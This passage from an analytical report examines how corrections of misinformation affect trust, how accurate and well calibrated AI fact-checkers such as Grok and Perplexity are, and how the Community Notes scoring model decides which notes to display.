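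Stein and Meyersohn compared debunking with confirming, but an annotator chooses between correcting and saying nothing. Readers could trust a journalist who debunks a claim less than one who confirms it, but as much as one who wrote about something else. The studies also left out claims that readers found outlandish.

Two Chilean experiments with 1,472 participants come closer to the annotator's choice because they included people who saw no fact-check. *Studying the downstream effects of fact-checking* (2023) found that political fact-checks made beliefs more accurate, but people who read them trusted the news less and saw the media as more biased than the control groups did. The loss was greatest when the fact-check debunked something that suited the reader's own politics. Correct fact-checks therefore did reduce trust here, though the trust lost was in news organisations in general.

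In *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024) tested whether warnings about falsehoods do broader damage by making people doubt everything. They showed 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong two Facebook-style posts, which contained fact-checks, tips for spotting misinformation or news coverage of the problem, depending on the group. Participants then rated two false and three true statements on a four-point scale.

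The fact-checks came in two versions, one stressing who made a false claim and the other stressing the claim itself. In the United States, both lowered ratings of the false statements by about 0.35 points, and the version about the speaker also lowered ratings of true statements by 0.11. In Poland, the two versions lowered ratings of false statements by 0.21 and 0.29, and the version about the claim also lowered ratings of true ones by 0.16. Since different versions had this side effect in the two countries, the wording probably didn't cause it. None of the effects in Hong Kong were significant.

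Other results from Hoes and colleagues suggest that the damage is modest, though they share Pfänder and Altay's worry about scepticism when most news is true, which looks like a reason to correct less. In the United States, both kinds of fact-check improved people's ability to tell true statements from false ones, while the tips and the news coverage did not. A follow-up survey there a week later found that all of the effects, good and bad, had gone. Most of the treatments had no effect on trust in any of seven institutions, which included journalists and fact-checkers. That is hard to reconcile with the Chilean result, unless the loss of trust is concentrated among readers whose own side has been corrected and so doesn't show up in an average.

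### Explanations and the identity of the corrector

If corrections reduce trust in the corrector, their wording may limit the loss. Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs (2024), in *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media*, showed 1,810 Americans 36 real posts, half of them misleading. Some participants saw the misleading posts with a bare flag credited to expert fact-checkers or to other users, while others saw them with a real Community Note that explained what was wrong. On a scale from 0 to 1, participants rated the trustworthiness of the expert flags at 0.59, the user flags at 0.57 and the notes at 0.63.

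The explanation seems to matter more than who gives it, since ordinary users' flags did slightly worse than experts'. Notes also had a larger effect on whether people recognised misleading posts. Trust rose least among the readers whose trust an annotator most needs. When a post favoured Donald Trump's side, replacing an expert flag with a note raised Trump supporters' trust by 2.3 percentage points, compared with 4.8 points on average. Trust did not rise significantly among people who said they seldom relied on fact-checks.

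All of the notes in this experiment were correct, and Community Notes contributors had already found them helpful. The results therefore can't show how much trust a wrong note loses, or whether a detailed wrong explanation does more damage than a wrong flag with no explanation. They also don't contradict Stein and Meyersohn, whose debunking articles were full of explanation and still attracted more distrust than confirming ones. Readers can trust an explained correction more than an unexplained one and still trust it less than a confirmation.

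The accurate posts, which had no flags or notes, also seemed less misleading to people who saw corrections elsewhere in the feed, by 3 to 5 percentage points. This is the implied truth effect again, and the opposite of the spreading doubt that Hoes and colleagues measured. Every misleading post in this experiment had a correction, so the lack of one was a stronger sign of accuracy than it would be on X. The statements in Hoes's survey had no labels, and participants had only a general warning to go on.

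An explanation has to be about the post rather than the system that labelled it. *Do explanations increase the effectiveness of AI-crowd generated fake news warnings?* reports a 2021 experiment in which some labels from a hypothetical system combining AI and human judgement explained how the system worked. People found these labels somewhat more informative but didn't say they trusted them more.

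Readers' attitudes to AI could also make its mistakes cheaper or more expensive than a person's. The research so far doesn't point in one direction:

| Experiment | Participants | AI compared with human fact-checkers |
|---|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues | 291 | Trusted about equally |
| Zhang and colleagues | 480 | AI alone rated lower in quality; human and AI together rated higher |
| University of Colorado Boulder | 370 | AI lowered belief in false news more, mainly among progressives |

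*When an AI Says It Is False* (Liao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for this inconsistency. People trust an AI fact-checker more if they think machines are objective and precise, and less if they think machines lack human judgement. Penn State's *Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons* reports that these two effects cancelled out. Participants thought AI was good at spotting suspicious wording, and humans better at weighing evidence from several sources. Checking whether a video is old footage is the kind of work people think humans do better.

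Zhang, Fang and Pan (2026), in *Fact-Checking Misinformation in the Age of AI*, asked people about the quality of fact-checks, while the study described in University of Colorado Boulder's *AI fact‑checking works, but mostly for progressives* (2026) measured how believable people found the news. A reader can think poorly of an AI's fact-check and still be swayed by it. An earlier experiment, *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (2024), also found that warnings credited to AI were modestly more effective than those credited to fact-checkers, other users or the platform. Zhang and colleagues' favourable result for joint work by humans and AI suggests that X could benefit from telling readers that humans voted on an AI's draft. But these experiments tested first impressions, so they don't show whether people forgive an AI's mistakes less readily than a person's.

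### Adding lost trust to the threshold

If a false correction makes people less likely to believe later correct ones, C_F, the harm from a false correction, should include that effect, and the threshold should rise. This is an inference from laboratory results. No field study has measured whether people who learn of a mistake by Grok or in a Community Note believe the next correction less. The size of the adjustment is therefore unknown, but an example can show what it depends on.

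In the European experiments on user comments, a false correction did about 0.9 times as much harm to readers' beliefs as a right one did good. If 90 of an annotator's next 100 corrections are right, then at full weight the 100 would do 90 units of good and 9 units of harm, for a net benefit of 81 units. A reader who discovers a false correction and then gives those next 100 corrections 10% less weight would lose 8.1 units of that benefit.

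| Readers who discover the mistake | Cost of a false correction | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 47% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.98 | 50% |
| 1 in 10 | 1.71 | 63% |
| All | 9.00 | 90% |

Lost trust would dominate the calculation if everyone got instant feedback, as in the alarm experiments, but would hardly matter if feedback were as rare as it probably is for most notes. (Readers who discover a mistake also stop being misled by it, but leaving out that harm would only lower the last threshold to 89%.) The result depends just as much on the assumed 10%, the 100 future corrections and the annotator's precision. If only 60 of the next 100 corrections were right, they would do 24 units of good on balance, and the trust lost from each discovery would reduce that by 2.4 units, instead of the 8.1 calculated earlier. Losing credibility therefore does less harm when an annotator is often wrong, and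 below a precision of about 47%, its readers would be better off trusting it less.

Trust lost through right corrections lowers C_M, the benefit of correcting a false post. If every correction, right or wrong, loses the corrector 0.1 units of trust, C_M falls from 1 to 0.9, C_F rises from 0.9 to 1.0, and the threshold rises from 47% to 53%. The Chilean experiments suggest that the loss is larger when a correction goes against readers' politics, while the American follow-up by Hoes and colleagues suggests that such effects may fade within days.

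An annotator's owner might not take all of this into account. If readers blame the news media or fact-checkers in general, as some of the Chilean participants did, part of the damage falls on other organisations. An owner who cares mainly about reputation also has a reason to be most careful with posts where someone could easily prove the annotator wrong, such as footage of a crowd. False corrections that are hard to check do less harm to the owner's reputation, but readers may believe them for longer.

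## How often are AI correctors wrong, and can their confidence be trusted?

Most evidence on the accuracy of AI correctors in everyday use comes from public answers by Grok and Perplexity's bot on X. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted 1,671,841 English-language requests for fact-checks between February and September 2025, or 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots. Professional fact-checkers rated a sample of the same posts. The researchers have since revised and renamed the paper, and Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check? True!*, quote its new figures.

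| | February 2026 version | September 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Requests counted | 1,671,841 | 1,555,275 |
| Posts that fact-checkers rated | 100 | 188 |
| Grok's agreement with a fact-checker | 54.5% | 57.9% |
| Fact-checkers' agreement with each other | 64.0% | 59.3% |

The first version, which Indicator covered, estimated almost 1.4 million requests. In the February version, Grok and Perplexity both agreed with fact-checkers significantly less often than fact-checkers agreed with each other. Perplexity agreed with them 57.7% of the time. By September, the gap for Grok was only 1.4 percentage points. The larger sample probably deserves more weight, but the gap narrowed mainly because agreement among fact-checkers fell by 4.7 points, while Grok's agreement with them rose by 3.4.

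Renault and colleagues also ran an experiment with 1,592 Americans, in which the bots' fact-checks changed people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. Participants' reactions split along party lines when they knew a fact-check came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity. Grok's mistakes may therefore mislead one party's supporters more than the other's, even when both see the same reply.

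### When the experts disagree

When two fact-checkers rated the same post as true, false or uncertain, they gave it different ratings about 41% of the time. They can't both have been right in those cases, so disagreeing with one of them doesn't prove that Grok was wrong. Grok's 57.9% agreement with fact-checkers therefore doesn't mean that it was wrong 42% of the time.

Counting every disagreement with an expert as Grok's error can overstate its error rate, because experts make mistakes too. Suppose each post has one right rating out of three, each expert finds it 75% of the time, and an expert who misses it is equally likely to choose either of the other two. Two experts would then agree on 0.75² + 2 × 0.125² = 59% of posts, about what the September version reports. Even an annotator that was always right would agree with any one expert only 75% of the time. Grok's 57.9% agreement would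 correspond to being right about 73% of the time, so its error rate would be 27% instead of 42%.

The model is crude, because experts probably misjudge the same difficult posts and some posts may have no single right rating. But even a perfect estimate of this error rate wouldn't be a false correction rate, because it includes several kinds of mistake, such as calling an accurate post uncertain or a false post true.

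When both bots checked the same post, they gave the same rating 52.6% of the time and opposite ratings (one true, one false) 13.6% of the time. In the remaining third of cases, only one bot gave a definite verdict. At least one bot must be wrong when they give opposite ratings, so their average error rate across all the posts they both checked is at least 6.8%. The real figure is presumably higher, since both bots can be wrong about the same post.

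Human raters also disagree mostly about degree. Wack and Warren asked two people to sort 100 of Grok's replies by whether Grok had called the post true, called it false, given a mixed verdict or declined to answer. The raters agreed on 84 replies, including 71 of the 72 that both had sorted as either true or false. They had much more trouble deciding when a qualified "true" becomes "mixed".

The same difficulty explains part of the conflict between Grok and Community Notes. Wack and Warren found 171 displayed notes on posts that Grok had judged true, and used an AI model to classify the notes' objections. 57% of the notes said the post's central claim was false, which directly contradicts Grok. But 37% objected to something else, such as the framing, a minor detail or missing context, so Grok and the note could both be right.

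### Errors on accurate posts and on false ones

To set a threshold, we need to know how often an annotator calls accurate posts false and how often it catches false ones. Wack and Warren's data allow a rough estimate for Grok. They took a 10% sample of replies from January and February 2026 that asked Grok whether something was true, and analysed its answers about 24,439 posts. Grok called 40.0% of the posts true and 37.9% false, gave mixed verdicts on 20.0% and declined to judge the rest. Perplexity's search model then judged 600 cases independently, 200 for each of the first three verdicts. If we treat Perplexity's judgements as correct and apply them to the whole sample, we get these rates:

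| Grok's verdict | Posts that Perplexity judged accurate | Posts that Perplexity judged inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| False | 14% | 68% |
| Mixed | 22% | 18% |
| True | 63% | 14% |

On this estimate, Grok's false correction rate is 14% and its detection rate is 68%. It also labels one false post in seven as true. Perplexity's own mistakes would make Grok look worse than it is, but any mistakes the two models share would make it look better. Perplexity couldn't settle 73 of the 600 cases. It received only the text of each post and a note saying whether there was an image or video, so the table provides little evidence about misdated footage.

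About 80% of Grok's "false" verdicts were right by this standard, but nearly half of the posts in the set were inaccurate. If Grok had the same error rates in a feed where 5% of posts were false, only about 20% of its "false" verdicts would be right.

For comparison, *Social Correction on Social Media* (Vithanage, Ransom and colleagues, 2025) measured how reliable ordinary users' corrections are. In the study, 150 Australian students each judged 20 claims, half of them true. For each claim, they rated their confidence from 0 to 100, wrote a comment endorsing or disputing it, and said whether they would post the comment. They said they would post 323 disputing comments, 79% of which disputed false claims.

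That is almost the same precision as Grok's, on a similar mix of true and false claims. But the students spoke up much less often. Their 323 comments covered only about 18% of the false claims and about 5% of the true ones. They seem to have used a higher threshold for posting than for forming an opinion, since only 65% of the disputing comments they would not have posted were right. The claims were different and the students couldn't be asked to research them for an hour, so these results can't show whether people or AI are better correctors. They do show that a corrector can be right four times out of five and still leave most falsehoods uncorrected.

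Newer models can be strongly biased towards calling true claims false. *From Leniency to Suspicion* (AlDahoul and Zaki, 2026) tested seven commercial models on 800 claims that PolitiFact had rated. The models had to answer "True" or "False" without searching the web. GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 called 68–70% of the true claims false. Their *balanced accuracy*, the average of their accuracy on true claims and on false ones, was 62% and 63%, so they must have identified over 90% of the false claims. The best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, had a balanced accuracy of 79%.

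If half the claims in a feed were false, the two models that most often called claims false would be right in only about 58% of those verdicts, compared with 50% for random guessing. A test that used only false claims would have hidden this problem and made both models look excellent. These were small, cheap models answering without search or extended reasoning, so their results are not a good guide to how a well-built annotator would perform. The test still suggests that evaluations of AI correctors should include true claims, and that using a cheap model to screen large numbers of posts is risky.

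AlDahoul and Zaki tested whether models judge a claim by who posts it. None of the seven models doubted people in lower-status jobs more than professionals, but all of them rated a claim as more likely to be false when the account had two earlier posts rated false. An account's record can be sensible evidence, but using it means that someone with a bad record may receive a false correction on a post that would have passed if another account had posted it.

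Many public tests of chatbots measure missed errors but not false corrections. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that 11 leading chatbots, tested on ten claims in the news in January 2026, repeated false claims more than 28% of the time. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) used 30 questions about false narratives from China, Iran and Russia and found that chatbots did surprisingly well. Both tests are useful, but a chatbot that called every claim false would get a perfect score on them.

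### How much depends on the evidence

The largest benchmark here is *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025), by the same team that ran the ChatGPT headline experiment described earlier. It tested 15 language models on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had checked between 2007 and 2024. The models had to choose one of PolitiFact's six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", or say that they didn't have enough information. In some conditions they also received summaries of six PolitiFact articles that software had selected for their similarity to the claim.

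| Model | Right rating without summaries | Right rating with summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27% | 86% |
| o1, a reasoning model | 42% | 87% |
| GPT-4o with web search | 77% | 92% |

The main measure was *macro F1*, which combines precision and detection rate for each rating and averages the scores for all six ratings. The summaries raised macro F1 by 233% on average. Reasoning added little. Web search helped OpenAI's models but not Google's, which rarely cited any sources.

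Each summary included PolitiFact's verdict, and the software found the summary for the right claim 98% of the time, so the models mostly had to recognise the matching article and copy its rating. The result therefore doesn't show that they became good at checking claims. Even without the summaries, GPT-4o with web search linked to the original PolitiFact article in 46% of its answers. *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) describes this as a common flaw in such tests, since the evidence often comes from the article that states the ruling and a model can copy the answer instead of verifying the claim.

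Copying is a good method if somebody has already checked the claim, as with Meta's labels on duplicates, but we can infer little from the 92% about what happens when a claim is new.

The six-point scale also makes the models look worse than they would as annotators. The best system gave 36% of "Pants on Fire" claims another rating, and these mistakes made up about 60% of all its errors. In most of them it probably chose "False", the neighbouring rating, and an annotator would correct the post in either case. The low scores without evidence are harder to dismiss, though the models are now old.

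Recent models check claims very well when they are given the relevant evidence without a verdict. *SciTrue* (2026) describes a system that checks scientific claims against tables and figures. After its developers added GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, it scored 96.2% on a development set that grades claims in pairs, and they attribute most of the remaining errors to flaws in the benchmark. A modern annotator's biggest weakness may therefore be finding the right evidence, especially if it doesn't exist yet.

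### Breaking news

Since February 2026, Full Fact has asked Grok 4, ChatGPT 5 and three versions of Gemini about claims shortly before publishing its own articles on them, so the chatbots couldn't copy its verdicts. In the first five months, it recorded 39 major errors, several of which involved more than one chatbot. Grok, ChatGPT and one Gemini model said that a fake picture of a broken window on a Ryanair plane was real. Grok also said that a fire near Glasgow's main railway station was an Iranian missile attack on Tel Aviv.

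Most of these errors were failures to recognise something false. A chatbot denied something true in only about four of the 39, as when Gemini 3.1 Pro said that genuine footage of a 2020 market fire was AI-generated. Full Fact mostly asks about claims it is about to debunk, so this doesn't show that false corrections are rare. Full Fact doesn't say how many questions it asked, so an error rate can't be calculated.

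OpenAI and Google objected that Full Fact had used their developer services instead of their consumer apps. OpenAI added that some questions linked to social media posts when they should have included the image or video itself. Google said that the Gemini models were out of date and that its website "consistently debunked" the same claims in a later retest. But by then, Full Fact's articles were available for Gemini to find.

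When Full Fact retested the chatbots after publishing its articles, every one that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture corrected itself. On other claims, some chatbots kept repeating their mistakes, and Grok replaced one error about New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, with another by saying he wasn't the mayor. Six of the 39 errors came after publication.

Grok's median response time in Wack and Warren's sample was 59 seconds. On posts that eventually displayed a note, the note typically appeared 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok, so Grok often answered before people had finished writing and rating the note. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) examined about 130,000 posts from the first days of that conflict and found that Grok gave inaccurate and contradictory answers.

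Models can also be too cautious about news. *LiveFact* (2026) tests them with the evidence available at particular points in a developing story. When that evidence clearly contradicted a claim, frontier models were still too cautious to call it fake 16.55% of the time, often labelling it "ambiguous". They gave a confident wrong verdict only 0.22% of the time. The models in AlDahoul and Zaki's test were too suspicious instead, but they had no evidence and no option to say they were unsure. A model's balance of errors depends on the evidence it has and the answers it may give, so a developer can't assume that a false correction rate from one setting will hold in another.

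### What calibration means for the threshold

A probability threshold works only if the annotator is *calibrated*. This means that, of the posts it rates 80% likely to be false, about 80% are false, and likewise for every other level of confidence.

This example uses invented figures for an overconfident annotator that corrects people only when it is at least 80% confident. Its designers chose that threshold because they think a false correction is four times as bad as a missed error. In the last column, each right correction counts as +1 and each false one as −4.

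| Stated probability that a post is false | Posts | Really false | Net benefit of correcting all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 100 | 55 | −125 |
| 80% | 100 | 62 | −90 |
| 90% | 100 | 74 | −30 |
| 99% | 100 | 90 | +50 |

The annotator corrects the 300 posts in the bottom three rows. This does 70 units of harm, so the annotator would have done better to say nothing. If its confidence had been accurate, the same corrections would have done 145 units of good. The designers chose the right threshold for their values but still got a bad result, because the annotator was right only 62% of the time when it stated 80% confidence.

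This annotator discriminates well enough, since the posts it is more confident about are more often false. Its designers can therefore fix the problem without a better model. They can check a sample of its past verdicts, learn that it is right only 90% of the time when it states 99%, and have it correct only the posts in the last row. This fix doesn't work for an annotator that is well calibrated but can't distinguish false posts from true ones. In a feed where 5% of posts are false, an annotator that gave every post a 5% probability of being false would be perfectly calibrated but couldn't identify which posts to correct.

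Recalibrating the AI's confidence requires past cases that resemble the new ones, so an adjustment learned on one feed can fail on another where fewer posts are false. This is harder with breaking news, because the correct answers for a new kind of event aren't known until after the AI has to decide whether to post a correction.

There is little evidence that language models' stated confidence is good enough to use without such checks. In *Truth in Contrast*, Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write that confidence in factual claims is still hard to estimate reliably, and propose calculating it from the likelihoods a model assigns to the same claim under factual and non-factual conditions. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that models expressed certainty about wrong answers in all five languages tested. It also notes that models rarely state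 their confidence unless asked.

Asking an AI corrector how confident it is may not help much. In Wack and Warren's check of Grok, Perplexity had to rate its confidence each time as high, medium or low. It chose "low" 71 times, but in 70 of those it hadn't reached a judgement. There were 355 cases where Grok had said true or false and Perplexity reached a clear judgement. The two models gave opposite answers in 64 of them, so at least one model was wrong each time, yet Perplexity expressed low confidence in at most one of the 64. A rule that trusted every judgement except the low-confidence ones would have let nearly all of Perplexity's mistakes through.

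The Australian students did better on average. Their average confidence in the disputing comments they would have posted was 78%, and 79% of those comments were right. But their confidence varied widely, and the averages could still match if they were far too sure of some judgements and not sure enough of others.

### Deciding whether to commit

Grok has to answer when asked, so its only threshold is for committing to a verdict, whether or not anyone set it deliberately. Suppose a wrong verdict in either direction does 4 units of harm, an unsure answer does 1, and a right verdict does none. If *p* is the probability that the post is false, the expected harm of calling it false is (1 − *p*) × 4, which is less than 1 when *p* is above 75%. Grok should therefore call the post false when *p* is above 75% and, by the same reasoning, true when *p* is below 25%. In between, it should say it is unsure.

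The range of confidence in which Grok should answer "unsure" depends on how harmful that answer is. If an unsure answer does 2 units of harm, half as much as a wrong verdict, the range disappears and Grok should always pick the more likely verdict. Unsure answers do cause some harm, since ChatGPT's uncertain verdicts made people more likely to believe false headlines in the earlier experiment. Publicly calling a claim false may also require a higher threshold than calling it true, because it means accusing someone.

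Grok gave a verdict of true or false on 78% of the posts it answered about. Perplexity rated about 18% of those verdicts wrong, which puts their average accuracy at about 82% by that measure. The weakest verdicts must have been less reliable than that, but estimating how much less would require calibrated probabilities.

Giving a model permission to abstain doesn't ensure that it abstains at the right times. In the PolitiFact benchmark, DeVerna and colleagues checked whether models said "not enough information" when the software had failed to find the matching article. The models seldom used the option, and when they did, the software had often given them the right article. A model that answers more often isn't necessarily more accurate, either. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025), a comparison across several languages, found that smaller models gave verdicts on more of the claims than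 larger models did but were less accurate. One of the smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B, declined only about 10% of the time and was right 63% of the time.

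## How does the human vote in Community Notes set a threshold?

Contributors to Community Notes rate each proposed note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and a statistical model turns these ratings into a score. X displays notes that score above a cut-off. This cut-off determines whether a correction is published, as a probability threshold does for an AI working alone, but contributors never have to estimate how likely the post is to be false.

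### How the model scores a note

Twitter's own researchers published the model while the programme was still a pilot. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, predict each rating by adding four terms:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + (f_u × f_n)

A helpful rating counts as 1, a somewhat helpful one as 0.5 and an unhelpful one as 0. The general mean, μ, reflects how favourably contributors rate notes overall. The rater intercept, i_u, is higher for generous raters. The rater and the note each have a viewpoint factor, f_u and f_n, which can be positive or negative. If the two factors have the same sign, their product is positive and the model predicts a higher rating. The model estimates these factors only from who has agreed with whom in past ratings.

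The remaining term, the note intercept i_n, is the note's score. It measures approval that neither generosity nor viewpoint explains. In the 2022 version, a note needed at least five ratings and a score of 0.40 or more to count as "helpful". A note with a score of −0.08 or less counted as "not helpful", and a note with a score in between stayed at "needs more ratings".

The main model still uses 0.40 as the cut-off for helpful notes. The cut-off for unhelpful ones is now −0.05 minus 0.8 times the size of the note's viewpoint factor, so a note with a factor of 0.5 has to score below −0.45 to be rated unhelpful. Notes that divide raters therefore tend to stay at "needs more ratings" instead of being rated unhelpful. This makes no difference to what readers see, since X doesn't display notes with either status.

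Fitting the model means finding the values that minimise the squared differences between predicted and actual ratings, plus a penalty of 0.15 times the square of each intercept and 0.03 times the square of each factor. Because the penalty on intercepts is five times as heavy, the model attributes approval to viewpoint where possible. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, calculated that the penalty on a note's intercept is equivalent to adding about nine ratings exactly as favourable as the model predicted anyway.

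### A note that only one side likes

Suppose that raters would give an average note 0.4, that left-wing raters all have a factor of +1 and that right-wing raters all have a factor of −1. Three notes have received 40 ratings each, all either helpful or not helpful:

| Note | Left-wing raters who found it helpful | Right-wing raters who found it helpful | Overall approval | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
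| A | 18 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 90% | 0.41 |
| B | 36 of 36 | 0 of 4 | 90% | 0.09 |
| C | 40 of 40 | Nobody voted | 100% | 0.10 |

Note A's average rating is 0.9, 0.5 more than expected. Over 40 ratings, that makes a surplus of 20. Dividing the surplus by 49 (the 40 real ratings plus the nine extra ones) gives a score of 0.41, so X would display the note if it passed the other tests.

Note B has the same surplus, but a left-wing factor of 0.49 accounts for nearly all of it, which leaves little for the intercept to explain. With that factor, the model predicts ratings of 0.98 from the left and about 0 from the right, almost exactly matching the actual ratings. An earlier version of Birdwatch only required 84% of ratings to be helpful, and would have accepted all three notes.

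Note C shows the effect of the heavier penalty most clearly. Nobody on the right has voted, so the ratings can't show whether the note is good or merely appeals to the left. The model attributes five-sixths of the approval to viewpoint because that explanation carries a smaller penalty. If both penalties were at the lower level, the note would score 0.29 instead of 0.10. In effect, approval from one side counts as partisan until the other side has voted, so a note isn't shown when the evidence is ambiguous.

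Because of the nine extra ratings, a note also needs a minimum number of ratings. A note with the same pattern of approval as note A needs at least 36 to reach 0.40, and even one that everyone on both sides found helpful would need 18. Laprevotte found 178,783 notes that had passed the main model's other tests and had good enough ratings on average, but too few of them. Among those at least 180 days old, 44.3% had received no further ratings from eligible contributors after the first day. These notes remain unpublished because raters have moved on, not because they disagreed.

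If one rater from each side now called note A "somewhat helpful", the note's score would fall from 0.408 to 0.396, even though both ratings would be slightly better than expected. If the two ratings arrived before X displayed the note, they would keep it hidden.

### Why the vote prefers misses

Wojcik and colleagues say they chose the heavier penalty because they valued precision more than catching every misleading post. They worried about "risks to our community and reputation" if Twitter made poor notes more visible. This is the argument about lost trust from an earlier chapter, but they didn't put a number on those risks. Because a score of 0.40 isn't a 40% probability, someone would have to check how many notes with scores near the cut-off are right to work out how many missed errors it treats as equal to one false correction. Bakalar and colleagues recommend this kind of check for other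 automated decisions.

Most of the filters around the model make it even harder to display a note. The main model requires a note's viewpoint factor to be between −0.5 and 0.5. According to Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores*, a rater's votes count in the final round only if the rater has made at least ten ratings and has a helpfulness score of at least 0.66. This score mainly reflects how often the rater's early votes matched a note's eventual status. Raters who write notes must also have a good record as writers. In the 2022 version, such filters removed about half of the raters.

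Raters who reject a note can tick "Incorrect" as the reason, which is the closest the vote comes to a direct test of accuracy. According to Community Notes' *Update ranking-notes.md* (2025), if many raters who would not normally be expected to tick "Incorrect" do so, the note needs a higher score to appear or can't appear at all.

Every note that qualifies then waits at least 30 minutes for more ratings. If a separate model predicts that the note will lose its helpful status, X can delay it by up to 180 more minutes, according to the Community Notes documentation. X calibrated that model to delay no more than 60% of the notes that eventually keep their status. So X accepts delaying many good notes to stop some bad ones from appearing briefly.

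Since late 2025, however, a second model called the Gaussian scorer has been able to approve notes with fewer ratings after the main model has evaluated them. Even so, X displayed only 91,670 (10.7%) of the 857,256 notes in Laprevotte's data for November 2025 to August 2026.

Laprevotte argues that X could display more notes without lowering their quality. With some safeguards, the proposed rule would accept a note if its ratings were at least as strong, on each of eight measures, as those of five notes that X had already displayed. It would have added 35,945 notes. X sometimes asks randomly chosen users to rate notes. Of their ratings of the added notes, 85.8% were "helpful" (leaving out "somewhat helpful"), compared with 86.5% for notes that only X's rule accepted and 92.0% for notes that both rules accepted.

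The drawback of adding the new rule to X's own is that accounts working together could more easily get notes displayed. In Laprevotte's simulations, five established accounts succeeded with 17.7% of the notes they targeted, compared with 4.0% under X's rule alone. Under X's rule alone, blocking notes is much easier than getting them displayed, since a single established account could block 24.4% of its targets. Adding the new rule reduced that to 5.6%.

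### Writers and raters as two detectors in a row

A false correction reaches readers only if a writer drafts it and the raters approve it. Suppose a writer drafts notes on 75% of false posts and 5% of accurate ones, like the imaginary annotator in the first chapter. Suppose also that raters approve 60% of right notes and 10% of wrong ones. If the writer's and raters' errors are independent, we can multiply their rates. Together they correct 0.75 × 0.60 = 45% of false posts and 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5% of accurate ones. For 1,000 posts, 200 of them false, the results are:

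| | Writer alone | Writer and raters |
|---|---|---|
| Right corrections | 150 | 90 |
| False corrections | 40 | 4 |
| Missed errors | 50 | 110 |
| Precision | 79% | 96% |

The vote prevents 36 false corrections and causes 60 more missed errors, so it is worthwhile if a false correction is more than 1.7 times as bad as a missed error. A second check is most valuable where false posts are rare. If only 20 of the 1,000 posts were false, the vote would prevent 44 false corrections and cause six more missed errors, so it would be worthwhile even if a false correction were only a seventh as bad as a missed error.

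Independence means that, among accurate posts, the ones that fool the writer are no more likely than others to fool the raters. This condition often doesn't hold. Suppose half of the writer's 40 false corrections are careless slips, and raters approve 5% of them. The other half come from a convincing but mistaken news article, and raters approve 55% of those. Readers would then see 12 false corrections instead of 4, and precision would be 88% instead of 96%.

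Shared sources can easily cause this, because a rater who checks a note by following its link sees the same mistaken article the writer used. Asking an AI may not help either. Grok apparently took its wrong date for the Boston protest video from the unapproved draft, so a rater who asked Grok about the video could have got the same wrong date and taken it as confirmation.

Shared beliefs are harder to deal with. Wojcik and colleagues warn that large groups may find a misleading note helpful because it fits what they already believe. The viewpoint factor can discount a belief that is common on only one side. But if both sides share a mistaken belief, the model attributes their agreement to the note's quality, and adding more such raters will only make the score look more certain.

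### How accurate are the notes?

In the study mentioned in the first chapter, Allen and colleagues (2024) took a random sample of 205 notes about COVID-19 vaccines from the year after December 2022. A team that included an infectious-disease doctor and a virologist judged 97% of them accurate. CIDRAP's *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say* reports that another 2% were partly accurate and one note (0.5%) was inaccurate. About half of the notes cited highly credible sources, such as peer-reviewed studies, and only 7% cited sources of low credibility, such as blogs and tabloids.

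This is strong evidence that the system can produce accurate notes on a divisive subject. With one inaccurate note in 205, the true share of inaccurate notes in that population is unlikely to be above 3%. Half of the notes dealt with claims about side effects and more than a third with conspiracy theories. But scientists have studied vaccines at length and a writer can usually find a good source, so the result may not carry over to notes on a video that is an hour old.

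The 97% also isn't quite the precision that the cost formula needs. Reviewers judged whether each note was accurate, but an accurate note can still be a false correction if it implies that an accurate post is wrong. And we can't tell from a sample of notes how many false posts had no note.

### Notes on posts that people asked Grok about

Wack and Warren (October 2026) provide evidence on both kinds of error. The earlier chapter on accuracy used their data to examine Grok's verdicts. They also looked for Community Notes on 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok to verify in January and February 2026. Contributors had drafted a note on 15.6% of these posts, and X was displaying one on 3.3% when the researchers checked. The table covers the posts that Grok had called true or false.

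| | Grok judged false | Grok judged true |
|---|---|---|
| Number of posts | 9,257 | 9,785 |
| Posts with a note calling them misleading | 25.4% | 10.0% |
| Share of those posts where X displayed such a note | 27.5% | 15.5% |
| Posts with a displayed note, out of all posts | 7.0% | 1.6% |

Multiplying the second and third rows gives the last one, within rounding. This doesn't require assuming independence, because the raters' figures come from drafts that contributors actually wrote. Writers and raters both helped separate false posts from true ones. Writers were 2.5 times as likely to draft a critical note on a post that Grok judged false as on one it judged true, and such a draft was 1.8 times as likely to succeed. Raters were also more divided about notes on posts judged true, and found them helpful 47.8% of the time, compared with 54.7% for notes on posts judged false.

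A detection rate of 7.0% is very low for posts that somebody doubted enough to ask about. It is about a third of the rate Mantzarlis found for X posts that AFP had fact-checked, probably in part because fact-checkers choose prominent falsehoods. In Wack and Warren's data, notes were also more common on popular posts. When posts are weighted by likes, the share of "false" posts with a displayed note rises to 11.1%.

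The 1.6% can't be read as a false correction rate, because Grok was the judge. The figure represents 152 posts, and 37.4% of the displayed notes on them did not dispute the central claim, as the previous chapter explained. Claude classified the notes, without a human check. One of these notes said that "the core story is true". Whether it was still a false correction depends on how misleading the rest of the post was.

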